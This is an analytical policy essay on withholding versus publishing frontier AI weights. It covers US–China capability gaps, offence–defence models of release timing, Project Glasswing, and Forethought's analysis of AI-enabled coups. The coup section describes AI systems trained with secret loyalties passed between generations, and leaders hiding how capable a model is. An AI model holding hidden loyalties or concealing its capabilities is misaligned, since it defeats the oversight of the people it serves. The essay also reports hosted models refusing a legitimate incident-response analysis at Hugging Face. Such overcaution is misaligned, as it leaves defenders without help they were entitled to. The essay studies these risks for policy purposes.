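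Since 2025 the public evidence has mostly concerned Chinese models. In June of that year a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related defence organisations, a count Reuters could not verify. In October Reuters reported that its own review of hundreds of tenders, patents and research papers had found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks on its own at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same work would take a team of planners 48 hours.

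These documents show what the PLA wants to buy and what suppliers say they can deliver, but not whether the systems work in the field. Suppliers also have an incentive to name a well-known model in their bids. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers deployment and is available in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). According to that translation, Chinese models can already support tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses have kept the army from deploying them widely. If so, a foreign model with slightly better answers would not remove the main obstacle, though a smaller and faster one might.

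The PLA can also choose among several suppliers. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building leading open-weight models. As Chinese models improve, an American release has to be more capable to give the PLA anything it lacks. The PLA may also prefer a slightly worse Chinese model if it fears hidden flaws in foreign software.

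### How far Chinese models trail

How much a release would help a rival state therefore depends on how far the state's own models lag behind, which several groups have tried to measure. On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about 8 months behind the American frontier.

CAISI adapted its method from school testing, treating each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the test results, giving equal weight to five subject areas, and then finds when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200 points roughly triples the odds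 of success, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of task:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Translating programs into another language (non-public test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private test) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
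| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched systems about two months old. Developers can choose tests that suit their model, and may have trained it on similar questions. CAISI settled on its tests before seeing the results, and included some that are not public. It is part of the American government, so it is not neutral, and it had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the exercises. But it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly, and its explanation of why the two estimates differ is convincing.

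Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to when the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In data to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In May 2026 Epoch compared open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American models are closed. It found that open models had lagged by an average of only 4 months since January, or 8 points on the index.

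The two estimates of the lag, 4 months and 8 months, were published within weeks of each other, and the choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. The lag nearly disappears on some measures. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that found a 3 percent gap, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Scores near the top of a test leave little room for models to differ, so that figure may understate the gap in ability. Neither users' votes nor a benchmark with scores this high is a good guide to which model could break into a military network.

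Testers have compared the models more directly on cyber operations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers two kinds of test run in July 2026. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 on the same network, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind by this test.

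The second test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and measured how close each model came to a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The American models had their safeguards switched off for the test, so it compared the models' ability rather than their willingness.

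Other estimates for cyber are similar. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best open model of June 2026, the Chinese GLM-5.2, 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber tasks.

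Recent rankings suggest that the overall gap may be widening again. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. In the autumn, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that counted against Chinese models. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese laboratories are finding it harder to rent American chips abroad and to distil American models.

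Together, these comparisons suggest that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly half a year in late 2026, with a longer lag for some kinds of hacking and almost none for mathematics problems. The comparisons mostly cover models that the public or outside testers can use, so an American company deciding whether to publish a model it has just finished may be further ahead than they suggest. They would also leave out any model that a Chinese laboratory had kept secret.

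### A release level with Chinese models and one far ahead

If an American company published a model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese army and police would gain almost nothing, because they already have a domestic model that does the same work. A Chinese laboratory might learn something from a different design, and the police might gain if the model were better at a language they care about. But publication would not noticeably bring China closer to military superiority.

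If the company published a model half a year ahead of China's best, China could immediately use something its own laboratories had not managed to build. If the model could turn 20 of 41 browser flaws into full control of a machine, Chinese hackers would go from a tool that never achieved this to one that often did. A six-month lead in this ability would have far more military value than the same lead in writing reports. The gain would be largest in the first weeks, before defenders had repaired the flaws the new model could find.

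China's shortage of chips widens the gap between what it gains from a published method and what it gains from published weights. A laboratory can use a method only as far as its own chips allow, whereas a weights file contains the result of a training run that the laboratory may not have had the chips to carry out. In his July post for Anthropic, *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own production is limited. If so, publishing the weights of the best American model would give China part of what the export controls on chips are meant to deny it. Anyone who supports those controls but sees no harm in publishing frontier weights would have to explain why keeping the chips from China matters more than keeping the models trained on them from it.

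Publishing a model that is only as capable as a rival state's own could still matter later if American companies made a habit of publishing and then moved ahead. But each company could stop, and publishing one model is a separate decision from promising to publish every future one.

### When openness is irrelevant

Amodei's claim of irrelevance holds for the case he had in mind, a model trained by a Chinese laboratory, whether in secret or not. Even if Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private, the Chinese state could still have obtained the model, because the company is under its jurisdiction. A ban on American businesses using Kimi K3, the proposal Amodei was answering, would not have taken the model away from the Chinese army either.

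Publishing a model affects how fast a company can improve its next one. 80,000 Hours notes that it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of open models generally lack the records of user behaviour that help closed developers improve theirs. But publication also attracts users and outside programmers. The net effect on Chinese capability is unclear, and probably small compared with the effect of chips.

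The claim does not apply when a leading laboratory publishes a model the rival could not yet build. The rival's capability then depends directly on the decision to publish, at least until it could build such a model itself. Even a secret project for the PLA could start from published American weights, and outsiders might not find out. According to Amodei, distillation leaves China a few months behind, whereas the weights would bring it level with that model on the day of release.

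Neither case fits late 2026 well. No public evidence shows that China has a secret model ahead of the American ones, and its shortage of chips makes one unlikely, though not impossible. The leading American laboratories have not published their best models, and the strongest open model, according to Tom's Hardware, is Chinese. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, scored 139.6, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had published a month earlier scored 145.3. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored 132.7, while DeepSeek-R1, from January, scored 139.3. Judged by this index, the two American releases gave the Chinese state no general capability that it lacked.

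So the argument about rival states is a weak reason to object to the open models that American companies have published since 2025, and no reason to forbid Americans to use Chinese ones. It is a much better reason not to publish a model like Claude Fable 5.2, though no company had proposed doing so. That reason would disappear if Chinese laboratories caught up, and become stronger if they fell further behind.

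Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 may have given a large gain in ability to any government with no capable laboratory of its own. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it could take over a small, weakly defended company network if someone gave it a way in. After that release, an American company could not have kept these abilities from such a government by withholding a similar model.

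## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

A developer that withholds a model delays everyone outside its own list of users, but the people it wants to protect may wait longer than the state it wants to stop. A foreign intelligence service can steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through intermediaries, or turn to its own country's laboratories. A hospital that wants to check its software for flaws usually has to wait until somebody sells or publishes a model that can do it, and so do the volunteers who maintain a small open-source program the hospital relies on.

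Even hosted access can leave defenders without help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the response after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The company wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and no proper trial has compared hosted models with models that defenders run themselves. Few hospitals have the skill and hardware to run their own model, as Hugging Face did.

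### When publication favours the attacker

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They were responding to the debate over GPT-2, a text generator whose full weights OpenAI held back for about nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the actual model to study.

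A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it some other way. Shevlane and Dafoe write that the actors who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new idea helps strong laboratories that had nearly found it themselves, while weights help anyone who could run the model but not train it. A Chinese laboratory short of training chips would be in the zone if an American company published the weights of a model far ahead of China's own.

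Defenders gain from publication if a good fix exists and they can spread it cheaply. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the update over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Defenders gain almost nothing from the publication of nuclear weapons technology, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

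Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Much AI misuse exploits habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that nobody can patch. By their reasoning, a model that finds software flaws is unusually good for defenders, because they can repair what it finds. A model that plans military campaigns or picks out dissidents is more like the centrifuge, because defenders have no comparable fix.

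Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same work, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible for people who might all show restraint together. A rival state's laboratories probably would not join them, so a government has to consider those laboratories when judging what withholding will achieve. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out wider effects such as military instability, and they did not design their framework to assess whether a release would change the balance between states.

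### Commey's model of waiting times

Commey expresses some of these ideas in a mathematical model with three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, defenders spread across many organisations, and opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get. If the developer withholds its AI model, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each wait a random length of time for an adequate substitute.

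Commey assumes that these times are exponential, so a group still waiting has the same chance of finding a substitute in the next month however long it has already waited. If the rate is *λ* a year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). Rates for independent routes add up, so each additional route shortens the average wait. A state with a rate of 0.5 from its own laboratories, 0.3 from distillation and 0.15 from theft would have a total rate of 0.95.

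In Commey's main example, the rate *λ* is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years, respectively. Immediate release would remove the wait for both groups. The value it adds for each group after one year is therefore the probability that the group would otherwise still be waiting, *e*^(−*λ*), multiplied by the value of the capability to that group.

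| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute after one year | Share of the capability's value that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adversaries with few routes | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

In the main example, release adds more for the defenders than for the adversaries if the capability is equally useful to both. The comparison reverses if the adversaries' rate is only 0.2, because withholding would then keep most of them waiting for years. Commey's own example of a reversal also raises the defenders' rate to 1.5, so release adds only 0.22 for them.

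Commey also compares how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. If a group finds substitutes at rate *λ* and the discount rate is *ρ*, its expected access under restriction is *λ* ÷ (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)). This rises with *λ*, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, restriction gives adversaries 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, while immediate release would give both groups more, at 2.86. The advantage that restriction gives adversaries is fairly small, at 0.19 discounted years.

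A capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Suppose it is worth five times as much to adversaries as to defenders, and that adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at a rate of 0.5. Release then adds 5*e*^(−2) = 0.68 for the adversaries and *e*^(−0.5) = 0.61 for the defenders, so the adversaries gain more despite finding substitutes faster. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives a reason to worry about this in cyber operations, where an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard every way in. Zhang recommends that developers describe the adversary's skills, money, infrastructure and patience, among other things, before they test a model. An opportunistic attacker with almost no other way to get the capability gains nearly its full value from release, however much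 or little state agencies gain.

### Four release policies and the cost of no return

Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, either hosted or for selected users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over time, minus a one-time irreversibility cost for the lasting losses that occur because nobody can recall published weights. Commey sets this cost at 0.38 for release with safeguards, 0.52 for minimally restricted release and zero for controlled access. At a discount rate of 0.35, losing 0.38 once is equivalent to losing about 0.13 every year, permanently. Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but Commey assumes the safeguards still deter 62 percent of opportunistic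 misuse.

With these numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.07, release with safeguards −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted release −1.96. The first two scores are close, and 1.72 years is near the two-year maximum that Commey allows, so the window's length is not a recommendation. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent of them, the window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access did best in only 7.7 percent of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges, and in 32.3 percent with wider ones.

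A defender-first window gives a head start only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. With *μ* = 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy, and *λ* = 0.95, a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance falls to 11 percent, and even an endless window would barely improve it.

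Commey chose the rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. Access in the model is all or nothing, so a partial substitute does not count. The model covers one AI system and leaves out its successors, so the frontier does not move. It also leaves out the possibility of a single leak that supplies everyone at once.

The basic version also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model but be unable to run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such costs concentrate the misuse risk of the largest open models among well-resourced actors. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, which develops GLM-5.2 and has an interest in publishing models. The argument seems right about amateurs, but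 it does little to address concerns about states, and the same costs prevent small defenders from using the models. When Commey added delays to the main example, immediate release with safeguards did better than the defender-first window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than adversaries did.

The faster adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model, the weaker the case for withholding it. Commey does not conclude that release is preferable, however, because the ranking of the policies depends at least as much on the assumed benefits of openness and the lasting downsides of each policy.

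### If the fear is a lasting lead

The model measures harm that builds up over time, as from a series of cyberattacks. A state's lasting military lead is a different kind of harm, with different defenders. Hospitals and volunteer programmers are among the defenders against hackers, but in a contest between states the main defender is the other government. An American company can give its own government an AI model that it withholds from everyone else. If it does, release adds nothing for the American army but, at a rate of 0.95, still adds 0.39 for the rival. Defenders outside the government still matter, because a country with well-protected ports and power stations is harder to coerce. But the comparison is much less favourable to release than it is for ordinary cyberattacks.

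The value of a delay also depends on whether it holds back attackers or a rival state. Preventing attacks for six months is a gain even if the attackers get a substitute afterwards. Keeping a rival state six months behind prevents lasting superiority only if the leader uses the time, for instance to build defences or the next model. Commey treats the frontier as fixed, which probably understates what withholding can do against a rival. A rival that obtains a substitute for this year's model may still be half a year behind the leader's newest one, and a developer that withholds every new model could keep the rival that far behind.

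A published model could at most let a rival catch up, but someone who fears that the rival would then pull ahead could include that danger in the irreversibility cost. In Commey's main example, release with safeguards scores 0.35 more than controlled access, so an extra expected loss of 0.35 would make the two equal. If a rival's permanent superiority counted as a loss of 10,000 units on the same scale, release would only have to raise its probability by about 1 in 29,000 to erase the difference. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, so the result would depend almost entirely on a guess. Controlled access can also do lasting harm, such as political capture of the company that keeps the model, and a similar guess about that harm would cancel out the first.

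The main example may also underestimate how quickly China could obtain a substitute. China's best models trail the American ones by about half a year, and an average wait of half a year corresponds to a rate of 2 per year. At that rate, China would have an 86 percent chance of a substitute within a year, and release would add only 14 percentage points. Commey warns, however, that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a state needs to obtain and use a substitute. The exponential formula is also a poor fit for a state that stays a fixed time behind. A state exactly six months behind would have no substitute until six months had passed and would then certainly have one, but the formula gives it a 39 percent chance of having one after three months.

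Once the state has an adequate substitute, withholding a model is worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse and lasting damage to outweigh what defenders and other users lose. A state may get a model good enough for repression early, since police can use one well behind the frontier to read messages.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decided in April not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model can find and exploit software flaws. Eleven outside partners received it at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.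 Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison argued that the restriction was necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic began moving members into a three-tier programme for vetted security professionals. It never set a date for publishing the weights, so this was controlled access for a growing list of users rather than Commey's window followed by open release.

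Organisations that owned the software could fix flaws quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The partners together had found over 10,000 serious flaws in their software, but Anthropic did not give the total fixed.

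Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, patched flaws much more slowly. Anthropic's figures show that 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6 percent) had been patched by 22 May (Openwall, 2026), and 629 of 5,087 (12 percent) by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). By November, the company's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94 percent of those. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to write patches.

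VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, separately counted only 202 fixes five months into the project, or 0.8 percent of all findings. The percentage is low partly because the findings include possible flaws that nobody had yet checked or reported. But most of the reported flaws were still open in November, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the figures, objecting that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing unpatched flaws would help attackers. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding on its dashboard, so outsiders can later check that the company has not altered the finding. Until then, they have to trust much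 of what Anthropic reports.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* instead objects that a company with limited staff and expertise will overlook some important software. If it misses a program that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people who depend on that program bear the consequences of a choice they had no part in. The June expansion reduced this problem but did not remove it. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools.

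Meanwhile, adversaries were getting substitutes for some of the model's abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests within weeks, although OpenAI could monitor its users and refuse their requests. But in July the best open model, Kimi K3, still failed to take control of a machine through browser flaws. The partners therefore had that ability at least three months before anyone who relied on open models. That was plenty of time for Mozilla, but many volunteer projects needed longer.

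### Did older open models match Mythos?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, doubts that Anthropic contained the capability at all. Its *Model Panic* claims that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and AISLE achieved comparable results on the same codebases with older open-weight models, but the original tests support only part of this.

For *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are not open-weight and are available to customers only through hosted access. Vidoc reproduced the flaws Mythos had found in FreeBSD, an operating system, and Botan, a cryptography library, but called its overall result "more mixed". The test shows that paying customers already had some of Mythos's ability to find flaws, while the providers could still monitor them.

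AISLE used open models, some of them very small. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. A rebuttal on the EA Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, says the models also received a description of the flaw and hints about its type. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a huge body of code, which is much harder than recognising it in a short extract.

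AISLE answered with a second test, described in *System Over Model*, of a program that sends a codebase through a small model piece by piece, without anyone choosing the extracts. The program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with one of the smallest models, and found new flaws in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent tester, clearbluejar, ran the program on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, and only a rerun cast doubt on that result. Cheap models can evidently find some of these flaws, but perhaps not reliably.

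A program that flags almost every file would also "detect" the right one. *Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, another security company, therefore considers whether a model has an acceptable rate of false alarms and can produce a working exploit. It adds that a model that needs ten attempts may still be worth using if each attempt costs a tenth as much.

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and Epoch AI treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. Anthropic found that every language model it tested could trigger browser flaws that testers had pointed out, but few could get much further towards a working attack. Anthropic ran its own models in this test, though the benchmark's creators verified the results. R Street is therefore partly right about finding flaws, but neither Vidoc's test nor AISLE's shows that older open models could match Mythos Preview at exploiting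 them.

Withholding the ability to turn a flaw into an attack probably delays criminals more than a major state. A state can employ engineers to find flaws by running thousands of cheap searches, and experts to turn those flaws into attacks by hand. A model like Mythos Preview would still let those experts attack more targets in less time, so withholding it limits the scale and speed of a state's attacks even where it cannot prevent them.

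## The power of those who keep the model

Withholding a model delays outsiders, but it also leaves its developer, and whoever can give that company orders, with an ability nobody else has. If the danger is that one actor gains power nobody can challenge, either of them could become that actor. A president with sole control of a superhuman model could use it against his opponents, and a company that owned such a model might stop obeying the president. In the notation used earlier, *p*₀, the probability of disaster if the developer withholds the model, could then be higher than *p*₁, and withholding would do harm even if it had no other drawbacks.

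Supporters of openness used this argument long before today's models existed. In 2015, Elon Musk said one reason for founding OpenAI was that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, expected that people would soon get most of their information through proprietary AI. In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he said the near-term social dangers of this were considerably greater than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open systems.

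### What openness does to a monopoly

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom quotes Musk's remark and partly agrees with it. He thought a single company was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to acquire most of the world's computing power, which is spread over many countries and which governments can partly control. Openness makes computing power matter more and private discoveries less, so it gives some protection against a company that wants to rule, but much less against a government.

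Bostrom also describes a case in which openness makes a takeover by a small group more likely. Large laboratories have a disproportionate advantage when each laboratory has to make all the discoveries itself, but if they all share their results, a small group may win by adding the last idea. Suppose that one laboratory with 100 researchers competes with ten laboratories of 10. If, without sharing, the chance of winning rises with the square of a laboratory's size, the large one wins 10,000 times in 11,000, or 91 percent. If sharing makes the chance merely proportional to size, the large one wins half the time and a group of ten people wins the other half. The square is only an illustration, but it shows why Bostrom thought the effect depends on whether ideas or chips are scarce. Chips seem to be scarcer now, which makes this case less likely.

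The drawback of openness is a closer race, in which a careful leader may lose its lead. Bostrom imagines that making a finished system safe takes another six months of work, or that the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the safety work. If each of *n* developers independently skips it with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 10 percent, this is 27 percent for 3 developers and 88 percent for 20.

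Publishing a model's weights reduces a developer's advantage more than publishing the code and scientific ideas Bostrom had in mind, because the people who download the model don't have to train it. But a company that releases last year's model can still keep this year's to itself. Even if it published every model immediately, it could run a million copies, while most people who downloaded the model could run one or none. Open weights therefore do more to limit a monopoly of knowledge than a monopoly of force, which also depends on chips, factories and soldiers.

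### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought describes how the people who control the best models might use them to seize power in a country. It considers AI that outperforms the top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and identifies three risks.

One risk is that a leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. Security forces in Leipzig hesitated to put down protests in 1989, but an army of machines built to follow the head of state would not. This danger could arise even if nobody was planning a coup when they ordered the machines. Forethought imagines a military that buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which takes priority if the two conflict.

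AI systems might also have secret loyalties. If AI replaced a company's researchers, the head of the company could order it to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, until a system loyal to him controlled the army's drones. Developers can already train a model to deceive its users, but only crudely. Forethought thinks it would be very hard today to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. That would change if AI systems replaced those colleagues.

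Exclusive access is the risk most relevant to withholding models. Forethought expects companies to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for safety reasons, and later from most of their own employees. A chief executive or a president could still demand unrestricted use. If AI was speeding up AI research by then, a model only months ahead of the public ones might be far more capable, and its few users could hack military systems or plan a takeover with help their opponents lacked. They might also be able to hide how capable the model was.

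Forethought includes established democracies for two reasons. The companies at the frontier are American, and the safeguards that have made coups rare in such countries depend on people. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be, so a plotter finds few helpers. A plotter with obedient machines would not need helpers, or control of the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough in past coups. An elected leader could also take power gradually. Governments lack the staff to use many of their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them investigate and prosecute far more of their opponents.

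All of this requires AI much more capable than today's, and the first two risks also require governments and armies to adopt it widely. Forethought's evidence consists mostly of scenarios. But a rival state would need the same kind of AI to gain permanent superiority, so anyone who accepts that fear can't fairly dismiss coups at home as science fiction. Many people would attempt one, given that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

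### Sharing access without publishing the weights

Forethought does not conclude that companies should publish everything. It accepts that terrorists and foreign adversaries could misuse some abilities, and proposes that several independent institutions get access to them. These include auditors, government AI safety institutes, and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. Who gets access depends on the ability:

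| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | A small number of users, supervised by several government bodies |
| Hacking | First those who secure critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Political and military strategy | Usually the public; otherwise at least employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

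Forethought thinks the worst arrangement is for only one actor to have a dangerous ability. Withholding the ability from everyone is safe only if no insider can get around the guardrails, because an insider who did would be the only one to have it.

Shared access has an advantage over open release because it lets an auditor use the best available model to search the army's drones for hidden flaws without giving the Chinese army the model. It is also better for finding secret loyalties in a model. Outsiders can study published weights, but Forethought wants auditors to also see the training data, the code and the record of changes to that code, which companies that publish weights often keep private.

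One advantage of open release over shared access is that nobody can take back a published model, whereas a company or a president can cut off the auditors when they are most needed. The institutions also have to be independent of one another. If the same president can dismiss the auditors, the safety institute and the officials who supervise the project, they amount to a single check. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. But it argues that no single person could remove some of them, and that the others will be harder to remove if developers and governments have implemented them efficiently and made a convincing case for them. Project Glasswing gave a dangerous ability to many organisations, which is part of what Forethought proposes, but Anthropic alone chose the organisations.

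Publishing the most capable models would not reduce the danger of obedient machines, and might increase it. A head of state who wanted an army loyal only to him could train an open model to obey him, with no supplier to object.

The argument for withholding models can also lead a government towards a single national project, which is what Forethought warns against most strongly. If models are too dangerous for rivals to obtain, it seems sensible to keep them all in one guarded place, where they would be harder to steal and there would be less pressure to race. But no equally capable laboratory could then check the project's systems for secret loyalties, no competitors would give the project a reason to share, and any hidden flaw would be in everything the government and the army used. Forethought would accept such a project only if other dangers made it necessary.

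### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Forethought recommends, among other safeguards, terms of service in contracts between AI companies and governments, because a government cannot rewrite these on its own. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tested how well such terms hold.

The Pentagon began using Claude for military work in 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then gave up every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control.

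In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these two exceptions too. Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* adds that he thought current models too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He also accepted that the military, not a private company, makes operational decisions, and described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

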